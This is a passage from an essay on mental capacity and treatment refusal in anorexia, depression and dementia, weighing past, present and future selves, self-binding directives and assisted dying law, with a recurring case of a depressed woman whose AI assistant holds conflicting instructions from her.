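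Tan and her colleagues called these "pathological values". *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) quotes a passage in which they list "devaluation of other aspects of life" among the changes patients reported. Some patients cared about avoiding weight gain above everything else. One knew the medical facts but did not believe she could die. The researchers could not tell whether she misunderstood the danger or did not care much about it.

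According to Jefferson's *‘Terminal Anorexia’, treatment refusal and decision making capacity*, they treated a value, however strange, as suspect only if it clearly came from the disorder rather than the person and affected the decision about treatment. To find out, they compared what patients cared about at the height of the illness with what had mattered to them before it.

A later study suggests that many patients would agree. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them thought doctors should override a refusal when necessary to save a patient's life. Many had resisted treatment and were later grateful for it. One hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left". But most thought legal compulsion was unhelpful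 when the patient's life was not in danger. Trusting their doctors and parents often mattered more to them than having a choice.

This is weaker support for overriding refusals than it seems. The researchers recruited through treatment centres, and 26 of the 29 were still in treatment, so the study would have missed most people who had left treatment in anger and everyone who had died. Only two of the women had ever been under a compulsory treatment order, although 15 described losing some freedom of choice.

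Illness can also affect a choice without changing the patient's values. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) argue in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* that anxiety can drive a decision while the patient sincerely gives another reason, and that inner conflict can make her preferences unstable. Jefferson distinguishes a patient who endorses thinness as more important than survival from one who would like to recover but is too frightened of gaining weight to go through with treatment. Overriding the frightened patient's refusal is easier to justify, because treatment would serve her own values. A doctor who overrides the other patient's refusal on grounds of incapacity has to claim that the patient's values are not really her own.

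### Four proposed tests

Several writers have tried to say what the standard test leaves out, mostly with depression in mind. Hindmarch and colleagues summarise four of their proposals, which amount to the following criteria:

- Consistency (Abraham Rudnick). A depressed patient's preference about treatment should match the one she holds when she is well. If it has changed, doctors should treat the depression before acting on it.
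- Minimal concern for oneself (Carl Elliott). The patient must care at least a little about what happens to her. Otherwise she is not accountable for her choice, even if she understands the risks and sees that they apply to her.
- Responsiveness to evidence (Jodi Halpern). The patient must be able to think through alternatives in a way that evidence could influence.
- A sense of the possible (Gerben Meynen). The patient must be able to see her future as containing a range of possibilities, which depression can distort or hide.

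Rudnick's test counts against Mara's wish to cancel physiotherapy and her friends' visits (C), which conflicts with the instruction she gave when she was well. She left no instruction about resigning. But the test also counts against her refusal of a second operation (B) if she would have accepted one before she was depressed, even though recovering from the first operation changed her mind. Checking for consistency can't distinguish a change caused by experience from one caused by illness. Rudnick was mainly thinking of people who have recovered from one depression and can say how they want doctors to treat the next. For a first episode, he thought doctors should follow the patient's best interests.

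Elliott thought some depressed patients who agree to take part in research fully appreciate the risks but do not care about them. Applying his test to Mara would mean asking how she expects to manage without a salary. She passes if she is worried about money but cannot face another week at work, but she may not pass if she does not care whether she can pay the rent. Hindmarch and colleagues object that it is unclear how a lack of concern for oneself differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not take away a person's capacity.

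Halpern's example is Ms. G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern argues that an overwhelming emotion can fix a belief about the future so firmly that the person only appears to deliberate. This argument fits Mara's third request best, because it suggests a way to test her belief that nothing will help. Her physiotherapist could ask what would change her mind. If she says two weeks of easier walking would, she is still responding to evidence, but if she says no result could count, she probably isn't. The test gives no reason to doubt her other two requests. It works less well for anorexia, since a patient may simply value thinness more than her life, and no evidence could refute that.

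Mara would have trouble on Meynen's test if she could not imagine an afternoon with her friends going well, or a version of her job she could manage. But three years of pain really have closed off some possibilities. An assessor would need to know which ones remain before deciding that she had failed to see them. Hindmarch and colleagues think the idea needs a more exact definition and testing with patients.

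Harcarik and colleagues offer a broader test, the ability to value, which consists of having values, having access to them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. A severely depressed person might have no values left that bear on a decision, or might be unable to draw on those that remain. If Mara still believes that friendship matters but this belief plays no part in her decision about the visits, her problem is access. Harcarik and colleagues would say that she lacks capacity only if the impairment is substantial and comes from a dysfunction of the brain or mind.

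This test has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether the patient's values are good, but some patients with anorexia seem to pass it. They value thinness, reason from it consistently and act on it. To find that they fail the test, an assessor would have to show that the illness had cut them off from other things they value. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins takes a more direct approach, which Harcarik and colleagues reject. She thinks patients can lack capacity when there is good evidence that they are making a serious mistake about their own good and they have a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Her criteria would cover both Mara's third request and most life-threatening refusals in anorexia, but they make the assessor's view of what is good for the patient part of the test.

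### How English courts stretched "use or weigh"

The Mental Capacity Act does not mention pathological values or loss of control. English judges have treated both as an inability to use or weigh information. Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, trace this reasoning to *Re W* (1992), a case from before the Act in which a court ruled that anorexia "creates a compulsion to refuse treatment".

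The leading case under the Act is *A Local Authority v E* (2012). E could understand the information about treatment, but Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that she could not weigh it because an "obsessive fear of weight gain" overpowered all her other thoughts. He authorised doctors to feed her against her will. The Act's code of practice uses the same reasoning in its example of someone with anorexia who understands the consequences of not eating, but whose compulsion not to eat may be too strong to ignore.

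This interpretation combines two problems that can occur separately. Fear may stop a patient from thinking about anything else, so she can't weigh the information. Another patient may weigh it and conclude that she should accept treatment, but be unable to go through with it. The second patient lacks control over what she does, but the courts' approach is loose enough to cover both cases.

As Mr B's case also shows, a finding of incapacity does not always lead to forced treatment. In *A NHS Foundation Trust v Ms X* (2014), the hospital asked the court to rule that further compulsory treatment was not in Ms X's best interests. She had anorexia and alcohol dependence, and after her forced admissions she drank heavily and lost weight again. The judge agreed that the admissions should stop. Jefferson describes a more recent case in which a 19-year-old asked to stop treatment and go home to die.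 The court found that she lacked capacity, but allowed treatment to stop because it was unlikely to succeed.

### How doctors decide

Doctors disagree about capacity in anorexia even when judging the same patient. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave doctors who treat eating disorders in three countries a description of a patient who refused treatment, and asked them to judge her capacity. Doctors who thought she still had capacity also had to say whether they would respect her refusal.

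| | Japan | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who answered | 53 | 85 | 85 |
| Thought she lacked capacity | 23% | 32% | 35% |
| Would respect her refusal, among the others | 7 of 41 | 30 of 58 | 37 of 55 |

(The 30 British doctors are 52% of the 58, although the article's text gives 44%.)

The differences between countries in the second row could easily be due to chance. In the third row, most of the Japanese doctors who thought the patient could still decide would have overridden her anyway, and so would nearly half of the British ones. The British doctors would not necessarily be breaking the law, because the Mental Health Act allows compulsory treatment of a mental disorder without a finding of incapacity. But the capacity test matters less in practice than one would expect from the debate about it.

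Takimoto also asked which factors matter in assessing capacity. Among the British and American doctors, 77% of those who thought the patient lacked capacity stressed pathological values, compared with 57% of the rest. So doctors on both sides already consider a factor that the standard test leaves out. In another study Takimoto cites, 48% of the patients whom clinicians judged to have diminished capacity had full capacity according to the MacCAT-T. Either clinicians notice something that the MacCAT-T doesn't measure, or they infer incapacity from the diagnosis.

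Some evidence supports the second explanation. For *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), Tan, Doll and colleagues surveyed 686 senior British psychiatrists, about half of those they contacted. About 72% agreed that patients refuse treatment because of the anorexia, so that the refusal does not fully reflect their true wishes. The statement was about patients in general and did not specify what any of them valued before falling ill.

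### Circular reasoning and double standards

If refusing food is a symptom of anorexia, and anorexia is the reason for judging a refusal incompetent, no patient with anorexia could competently refuse food. Peter Jackson acknowledged in E's case that someone with severe anorexia may be in a "Catch 22" of this kind. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes an observer at a hearing about a woman called Pam, who was surprised that the psychiatrists had so much trouble showing why Pam lacked capacity. Pam spoke eloquently, and the observer felt that everyone had assumed she lacked capacity because of her illness. The article's response is that anorexia can badly distort thinking about food and weight while leaving thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact.

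That reply explains how an eloquent patient could lack capacity, but it does not show that Pam did. To avoid circular reasoning, an assessor needs evidence besides the refusal itself. The patient might say that fear is making the decision for her, or keep changing her mind, or be giving up things she still says she values. Similarly, Mara's wish to cancel everything can't be the only evidence that depression is causing it.

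A second objection is that we let healthy people act on bad values. Someone may risk their life on a mountain or ruin their health through overwork, and no court will ask whether ambition has overpowered their other thoughts. The philosopher Jennifer Radden points out that a patient's preference for thinness over survival can be coherent and consistent. An assessor would struggle to say what is wrong with her decision-making without bringing in outside values. The philosopher Louis Charland answers that late-stage anorexia is a passion that controls the person's thinking and leads her to reason in its defense. This may be true of many patients, but it is also true of some ambitious people.

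Ms X's case shows how unevenly courts can apply the standard to one person. The judge found that she had capacity to make decisions about alcohol but not about her anorexia, although both were endangering her life. The experts said she could weigh up when and how much to drink and knew that drinking could kill her. Craigie and Davies argue that courts could have treated alcohol dependence as a problem of control, as they do anorexia, and that unacknowledged value judgements help explain why they have not. The experts may have been right that Ms X's drinking responded to events in a way that her eating did not. But if knowing the danger was good evidence that she had capacity to make decisions about alcohol, it should also have counted as evidence that she could make them about her anorexia.

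Harcarik and colleagues deliberately exclude healthy people by requiring evidence of a dysfunction, because otherwise doctors would be too likely to override values that are merely unusual. This is a sensible precaution, but it allows the same inequality as the Act, under which Mara could lose the right to decide but her stubborn neighbour could not.

### When there is no earlier self

Tan's way of identifying pathological values works best for someone who fell ill as an adult, but many people develop anorexia in their early teens, before they have settled values about work, relationships or their own death. In *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023), the researcher Rosiel Elwyn describes an eating disorder that began at the age of eight and had lasted 23 years. In a case like this, a court would learn very little by comparing the adult's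 wishes with those they had before the illness, at seven.

Illness can also make it hard for patients to say what they value now. In interviews reported in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, four of eight patients had this difficulty, and one felt she had lost touch with "what I value really". In *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues (2022) suggest judging whether a motive is authentic over a longer period of a patient's life, including the time after treatment, when she may no longer endorse her drive to stay thin. That helps explain a refusal in hindsight, but a doctor has to decide before anyone knows what the patient will think later.

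Jefferson thinks that when a patient identifies completely with her illness, doctors should stop claiming to know what she really wants. If they treat her by force, it would be more honest to say they are doing it for her good. This seems right, and it also makes the decision easier to challenge, because the doctors then have to show that treatment is likely to help. Mara is an easier case because her depression is recent.

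### The dispute over "terminal anorexia"

In 2022 the American doctor Jennifer Gaudiani and two co-authors proposed a diagnosis of "terminal anorexia", for patients who want to stop treatment and receive palliative care or, where the law allows it, help to die. They gave four criteria:

1. The patient has anorexia nervosa.
2. She is at least 30.
3. She has persistently engaged with high-quality treatment from a range of specialists.
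4. She has capacity, and says clearly and consistently that she understands further treatment to be futile, chooses to stop prolonging her life and accepts that she will die.

Alyssa Bogetz, a co-author of the paper, had severe anorexia and died before it appeared. She wrote that some of her doctors could not believe her illness was terminal.

Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, defend the proposal, arguing that without it patients face endless pressure to repeat treatments that have already failed. They also think doctors who remember grateful survivors tend to forget the patients who died despite being treated by force. In one group of 109 patients under compulsory treatment orders, doctors ended 24% of the orders because treatment was not helping. This is a useful corrective to the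 gratitude in Tan's interviews.

They compare anorexia to kidney failure, which is treatable but becomes terminal if a patient refuses dialysis. Jefferson replies that doctors do not normally call kidney failure terminal when dialysis would keep the patient alive. She also cites a 2024 study in which patients who met the proposed criteria improved physically with treatment as much as other patients did. In her view, treatment becomes futile only when the patient can no longer engage with it.

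This creates a problem for the fourth criterion. A patient who believes her body makes treatment futile, whether or not she engages with it, has misunderstood her situation. If she understands that recovery depends on her taking part but is too afraid to do so, the illness may have undermined her control over the decision. *First, do no harm*, a critique by clinicians, adds that patients with anorexia can often recite the risks without appreciating that the risks apply to them. But a patient could also accurately predict, from many failed attempts, that she will not manage another, and Jefferson accepts that it can be too much to ask someone to keep hoping. Her argument is therefore stronger as an objection to the label than as an objection to every request to stop treatment.

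Elwyn objects that the label could help make itself true. Clinicians repeatedly told Elwyn that the illness was beyond help and would be fatal, and at times treatment seemed pointless because of those predictions. When one hospital team agreed that there was nothing more to do, Elwyn felt relief and grief, and attempted suicide soon afterwards. Yager and colleagues had dismissed some warnings about the label's effects as doomsaying without evidence, and argued that calling a cancer terminal does not make it grow. The comparison fails because recovery from anorexia, unlike the growth of a tumour, depends partly on whether the patient thinks recovery is possible.

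One person's history can't show how most patients would react to the diagnosis, and Elwyn accepts that some would find it validating. The label also seems unnecessary for stopping treatment that is doing no good, since English courts have allowed such treatment to be stopped without it. Elwyn also doubts that patients need the label to get palliative care.

Mara's belief that nothing will help could come true in a similar way, because physiotherapy can't help her if she stops going. Her physiotherapist might eventually have to accept that she has stopped, but can do so without agreeing that physiotherapy would never have worked.

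## Should the person before, during or after the suffering decide?

When a patient refuses treatment, doctors may compare her refusal with what she valued before she fell ill, or expect her to thank them later. Either way, they are looking for her will at another point in her life. Before her depression, Mara asked her AI assistant to keep her physiotherapy and her friends' visits going. Now she wants both cancelled. If she recovers, she will have an opinion about which wish the assistant should have followed. Philosophers often speak here of her past, present and future selves, without necessarily meaning that these are different people.

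### What the person in pain knows

The case for letting the person decide during the suffering starts from how hard it is to imagine severe suffering from outside. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, quotes the journalist Jacobo Timerman, whom the Argentine military regime tortured in the late 1970s. Timerman often wondered how to convey that pain and always concluded that it was impossible. Vinding thinks people also struggle to imagine their own suffering when they aren't in it. He writes a great deal about suffering, yet whenever he suffers at all intensely, he is surprised by how bad it is. He compares this to binocular rivalry, in which a person can see only one of two images at a time.

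Looking back may not help much either. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, reports that he often can't recall how awful his own worst experiences felt. If he and Vinding are right, Mara may judge how hard a visit is on her as poorly after she recovers as she did before she became depressed.

Knowing how bad something is does not automatically give a person the right to decide about it. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives a thought experiment in which you can either die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Suppose you choose the torture. During that week you would almost certainly want to reverse your choice. Years into the bliss you might think it had been worth it, and if the torture began again you might change your mind again. The essay concludes that there is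 no objective answer, because every judgement comes from some moment in the life.

Tomasik agrees that there is no impartial point from which to judge, and sides with the person in agony. He suggests a test based on consent. A later good can outweigh someone's suffering if she would agree at every moment to go on suffering for it, but not if at any moment she would give up everything to make the suffering stop. In Vinding's version, no good can outweigh the suffering when the person finds it unbearable, so that she could not consent to it even if she tried her hardest, and also thinks that no good could outweigh it.

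Both writers cite Dax Cowart, an American pilot. In 1973, when Cowart was 25, a gas explosion killed his father and severely burned two-thirds of Cowart's skin. For months he asked to be allowed to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life. He still wished he had died instead of going through the treatment, and thought no happiness could make up for it.

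The spinal surgeon in Ms B's case knew of patients who were later glad that doctors had ignored their wish to die. Cowart's case is a useful counterexample because it shows that a person can be happy afterwards without thinking that the treatment was justified. But we can't infer from one man's verdict how most people would feel, and Cowart is famous partly because his verdict is unexpected.

The argument also has a limit, because Vinding and Tomasik mainly ask whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering, including other people's. Mara dreads her friends' visits, but she could probably sit through one, and she might agree to if she thought it would help. In that case, neither writer's test would give her present wish special priority.

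Tomasik sides with the person in agony but raises an objection to his own view. Someone feeling extreme pleasure might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it, and we would not usually defer to what they want at that moment. He has no argument for treating the two cases differently, and says only that his view fits his moral intuitions.

Another problem is that pleasure and pain both "reduce the priorities of almost all one's other goals", as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky observed in a passage Tomasik quotes. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, distinguishes cravings from desires based on reflection. A craving is a felt need to change one's present experience, such as the need for a headache to stop. Gloor thinks cravings are what make an experience bad for someone, but he also calls them near-sighted, because they are directed at immediate relief and may work against the person's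 own goals.

So the sufferer's insight covers only part of what she has to judge. Mara knows better than anyone how much a visit exhausts her, but to decide whether it is worth having, she also needs a sense of what her friends mean to her, which she may have lost. If a happy person can't see how bad suffering is, as Vinding's comparison with binocular rivalry suggests, a suffering person may likewise be unable to see how good anything else is. Mara's assistant should therefore believe her about how much a visit exhausts her, but has less reason to believe her when she says that the visits do no good.

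### Being glad afterwards

People usually trust later judgements over earlier ones. As the Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes, we tend to think an elderly person looking back is well placed to assess her choices. In 1975, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone applied a similar idea to compulsory treatment. Under what he called the "thank you" theory, treating someone by force is justified partly because she would be grateful once she recovered.

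However, a helper can't consult the future self, and L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why her view can be hard to predict. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Having a child can be both. A person deciding whether to have one can't simply imagine each outcome and choose the one she values more, because she doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her, and it may replace the values she is using to decide.

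In one of Paul's examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it. Their testimony is hard to use, because becoming a vampire may make people like being vampires, whether or not it was a good idea. Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

Paul's problem is worse for Ms B than for Mara. Ms B had never lived outside hospital with a ventilator, so she could not know what she would think of it. Mara had been in pain for well over two years before she became depressed, and in that time she saw her friends and went to physiotherapy. Recovery from depression would return her to a life she has already experienced, even if she can't now imagine enjoying it.

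Even an accurate prediction that someone will be grateful may be a bad reason to act. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a young teenager who has a baby. The girl will probably love her child and be glad that she had him, which seems reasonable. But it doesn't follow that she should have had a baby at that age. Her gladness comes from her attachment to a particular child, who exists only because of her choice. If she had waited, she would have been just as glad to have had a different child.

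Harman's argument suggests sorting cases of later gratitude by whether the reasons for it existed before the decision or the decision created them. If Mara is later glad that the visits continued because she still has the friends she valued all along, her gratitude is decent evidence that continuing them was right. If her assistant had gone along with her resignation and she later loved a job she found as a result, her gladness would be much weaker evidence that sending the letter was a good idea.

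In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good for her from another. After an experience transforms someone, what she now wants may be better for her than what she used to want. But a different transformation might have been better from her earlier standpoint.

Suppose Mara's friends stop coming, and after two years she is a contented recluse who finds company tiring. An evening alone might then be better for her than one with friends, and a helper who forced company on her would be making a mistake. But from her standpoint today, a future with her friends in it could still be better. Her later contentment would not show that cancelling the visits had been right.

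### Earlier instructions and dementia

The earlier self's claim is hardest to assess in dementia, because the later self may not remember having made any plans. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She said she was reading mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she took great pleasure in peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

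The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a cheerful woman with dementia, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might develop once she had dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to decide whether to follow the document even though she showed no sign of wanting to die.

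Dworkin would follow the document. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life goes well by one's own standards. Margo's critical interests might include not ending her life in a state she would have found degrading. She can no longer form critical interests, but he thinks she still has the old ones. On his account, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone who has lost that ability can't use it to cancel her earlier decision, so he thinks the decision stands.

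In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that Dworkin gives too little weight to Margo as she is now. Many people don't organise their lives around the kind of overall plan he describes, and those who do may sign a document without knowing much about what dementia will be like for them. A competent patient can change her mind when she learns more, but Margo can't revise her document even if her life with dementia turns out to be pleasant. Dresser has also drawn on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. If very little connects Margo psychologically to the woman who signed, it is less clear why that woman should be able to decide for her.

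The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions a different part of Dworkin's argument. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just want them. A person who values something thinks it worth wanting, and would regard ceasing to care about it as a loss or a mistake. One patient she discusses dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but took pride in helping with a scientist's research. He could not have given a coherent account of his life as a whole, but Jaworska thinks autonomy doesn't require this. If she is right, patients keep some authority for much longer than Dworkin allows, although they may need help to act on their values.

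I think Dresser and Jaworska have the better case about patients like Margo in the early and middle stages of dementia, while Dworkin's argument is strongest once a person can no longer value anything.

Mara's case differs from Margo's in two ways. First, Dworkin's argument applies only to people who have lost the ability to run their own lives. Most depressed people have not, so under his theory what Mara wants now would usually override her earlier instruction. Second, following Margo's document could end a life she enjoys, whereas Mara's instruction was meant to protect her from a life she doesn't enjoy. Dresser would set Margo's document aside mainly out of concern for how Margo actually feels, and the same concern for Mara could be a reason to continue the visits.

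### Desires that have lapsed

Any earlier wish raises the question of why it should count once the person no longer has it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. Now he has no wish to write poems. If past desires counted in the same way as present ones, he would still have a reason to write poems, and perhaps a strong one if he had held the desire for many years. Most people find this hard to believe.

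Parfit describes some desires as conditional on their own persistence. If I plan to go swimming tomorrow, I normally want to swim only if I still feel like it then. Mara's instruction might have been like this, in which case it expired when she stopped wanting visitors. Or she might have meant it to hold especially then, because she had seen what isolation did to someone else. Her words fit either reading, and her assistant didn't ask which she meant.

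Parfit's example of a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman removes this ambiguity. A young socialist who will inherit vast estates intends to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid of losing his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably see herself as bound to the young man, and feel that his older self cannot release her.

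The wife's position is close to that of Mara's assistant, but the young man had told her exactly what to do if he changed his mind. This kind of loyalty can be troubling, since some people lose their ideals through cowardice or comfort and others lose them because they have learned something. The wife would need to know which had happened to the young man before she could be confident that keeping her promise was good for anyone except the peasants.

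### Adding up the selves

Instead of choosing one self, a helper could try to give each some say. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a weighted sum. Each self assigns a utility to each option, and the value of an option $X$ is

$$V(X) = w_1U_{\text{past}}(X) + w_2U_{\text{present}}(X) + w_3U_{\text{future}}(X)$$

where the weights add up to 1. The proposal assumes that we can compare utilities across selves, which raises many of the same difficulties as comparing them across people.

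Here are made-up scores for Mara, on a scale from 0 to 10. The future self in the table is one who has recovered.

| | Past | Present | Future | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.55, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the earlier instruction | 10 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 | 4.25 |
| Follow the present wish | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Moving a twentieth of the weight from the future self to the present self reverses the answer. With these scores, keeping the instruction is always the better option if the present self has less than about 47% of the weight, and always the worse one if she has more than about 56%. In between, the result depends on how the other two selves share the rest. So the argument is mostly about whether Mara's present wish should count for roughly half of the decision.

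The result depends even more on whether she recovers. Suppose that a future Mara who is still depressed would give the same scores as she does today. With the first set of weights, keeping the instruction then comes out ahead only if she is at least 98% likely to recover, which nobody treating depression can promise. The calculation assumes that keeping the visits does not affect her chance of recovery. A helper who thought company would improve that chance would have to include the improvement.

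There are several ways one might try to fix the weights:

- By time. Mara has been depressed for four months and might live for another forty years. Weighting the selves by how long they last gives nearly everything to the future, and would allow a helper to impose almost any misery now for a long enough benefit later.
- By psychological closeness. We might give more weight to selves who share more of the decision-maker's memories, character and aims. But the recovered Mara may resemble the earlier Mara more than either resembles her now. Measured from today, both of them would lose weight, whereas measured from after recovery, the depressed Mara would.
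- By past sacrifice. Pettigrew suggests that we can owe something to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from. Mara put up with many painful hours of physiotherapy to stay mobile. This seems a good reason not to ignore what she wanted then, but if the exercises have stopped working, those hours are no reason to do more.
- By who bears the cost. The present Mara is the one who has to get dressed and talk to people. This favours her, but it favours the present self in every decision with delayed benefits, including going to the dentist.

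Pettigrew does not claim that there is one correct set of weights, and none of these considerations could justify choosing 0.5 over 0.55. The sum can still be useful, because it shows when the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. If Mara found visits only mildly unpleasant, and scored cancelling them at 3 instead of 8, keeping them would have a much higher total with either set of weights.

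It also encourages a search for other options. Suppose one friend could come for half an hour instead of three friends for an afternoon, and the past, present and future selves would score this 8, 5 and 8. Its total would be 6.5 with the first set of weights and 6.35 with the second, higher than the totals for both original options. A helper who finds a compromise like this, and gets Mara to agree to it, no longer needs to know the exact weights.

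A deeper objection to the whole method is that a weighted sum can never make Mara's will structurally decisive, in Groll's terms, as Bob's was. It can only make her will substantially decisive, like Carl's, because strong enough considerations on the other side would always outweigh it. If Mara has capacity, she arguably has the same authority over her afternoons as Bob had over his feeding tube. The sum would then still be a good way for her to think about the choice, but not a good reason for anyone else to overrule her.

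### Binding a future self

Some people with severe, recurring mental illness write self-binding directives, which tell clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse treatment at the time. The idea dates from the 1970s. Such a directive is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

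In outline, a directive would work as follows:

1. While she is well, the person writes down the signs that an episode is starting, the treatment she wants, and the refusals she expects to make. Someone checks that she has capacity to write the directive.
2. When the signs appear, clinicians compare them with her description and assess whether she still has capacity to decide about treatment.
3. If the conditions in the directive are met, they give the treatment she asked for, despite her refusal and within whatever the law allows.
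4. After she recovers, she can revise the directive or withdraw it.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes the second step as the main obstacle to a widely accepted model. People write these directives because past treatment came too late, and they want clinicians to intervene early. But early in an episode a person may still have capacity, in which case clinicians would be overriding the refusal of someone who can decide for herself. If they wait until she has clearly lost capacity, the directive may not prevent the harm she wanted to avoid.

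Bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and often of depression, is probably the best case for these directives. Episodes tend to recur, and people usually regain capacity between them. The person writing the directive has therefore already been through such an episode and recovered, possibly several times. Dworkin's Margo had never experienced dementia when she wrote her directive, and would never recover from it to say whether she had been right.

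Gergel and colleagues ran the first large survey of what such people think. In late 2017 they sent a questionnaire to 20,134 people on the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77%) thought self-binding statements were definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) thought they were not. The researchers then analysed the reasons given by 565 of these respondents, some of whom gave more than one.

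| Reason or concern | In favour (463) | Neutral (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical problems in writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Loss of rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Many supporters described their wishes during an episode as false or as belonging to someone else. One who already had such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me". An opponent enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Another opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". A common practical worry, and a very ordinary form of Parfit's problem, was that the author of a plan would change her mind and not update it.

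These answers deserve some weight because 62% of the 565 respondents had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained there. Supporters were no less likely than opponents to have been detained (36% against 25%), so inexperience of compulsory treatment does not seem to explain their support.

However, the true level of support may well differ from 77%. Only 5.6% of those contacted, including carers, completed a questionnaire, and people who like the idea of planning ahead were probably more likely to do so. Respondents were told that some people think such a statement is a good idea, then asked whether an advance care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. The question didn't mention being held or medicated by force, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had. Most were presumably fairly well when they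 replied, so the survey is good evidence of what people want before and after an episode, but not of what the same people would say during one.

Gergel and colleagues argue that the results count against the position of the UN disability committee, which rejects involuntary treatment and the idea of impaired capacity. I think they are right that a blanket ban would take away something many patients want. That doesn't justify imposing these directives on the minority who object, and a voluntary scheme wouldn't need to. The harder cases involve people who sign a directive and later change their minds for good reasons.

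### What the law allows

By 2021, according to Gergel and colleagues, mental health laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia had begun to provide for self-binding directives. The Netherlands has had a specific procedure for them since 2008, under which a judge must authorise compulsory treatment.

The law in England and Wales gives more weight to advance refusals of treatment than to advance requests. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a treatment. Doctors must generally obey it if she later loses capacity, although they can sometimes override it when treating a mental disorder under the Mental Health Act. She can't use an advance decision to demand treatment. The Mental Health Act 2025 adds advance choice documents, in which people can record their wishes about future psychiatric care. Clinicians must consider these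 wishes but don't have to follow them, and the usual legal conditions for compulsory treatment still apply even if the person requested it in advance.

*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments for and against these directives in 50 articles and found that supporters appeal to the patient's autonomy. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* reports that the researchers want pilot schemes with capacity assessments, informed consent, help with drafting and independent review. They also want the directives stored securely where clinicians can reach them in a crisis.

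Mara's instruction has much less authority than a directive of this kind. She gave it before her first depression, so she didn't know what having visitors while depressed would be like, and she never said it should apply even if she later objected. Under English law, she could withdraw it at any time while she has capacity. If she lacked capacity, whoever decided for her would have to consider it as part of her best interests, along with what she wants now. After she recovers, she can write a better one that says how long to wait before cancelling anything, which friend to call, and whether she was glad the visits continued.

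## How do assisted dying laws treat a wish that comes from suffering?

Mara can withdraw her instruction about visitors, or write a better one after she recovers, but an assisted death is irreversible. Most countries that allow assisted dying require the person to be suffering badly, but suffering is also a reason to ask whether they would still want to die if treatment helped them. Dutch and Belgian law leave it to doctors to examine each case. Canada's government wants to keep excluding people whose only condition is a mental illness. A bill that British MPs rejected in September 2026 would have required death to be near.

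"Assisted dying" covers both euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at her request, and assisted suicide, in which the patient herself performs the act that ends her life.

A request to die has less authority than a refusal of treatment. It was unlawful for Ms B's doctors to go on treating her against her will, but a Dutch doctor never has to agree to euthanasia. The foreword to Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch review committees, points out that euthanasia is not a right, and that a patient must convince both her own doctor and a second one that her suffering is hopeless. In Groll's terms, a competent patient's will is structurally decisive when she wants to stop the process, but not when she wants it to go ahead.

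### The Dutch criteria

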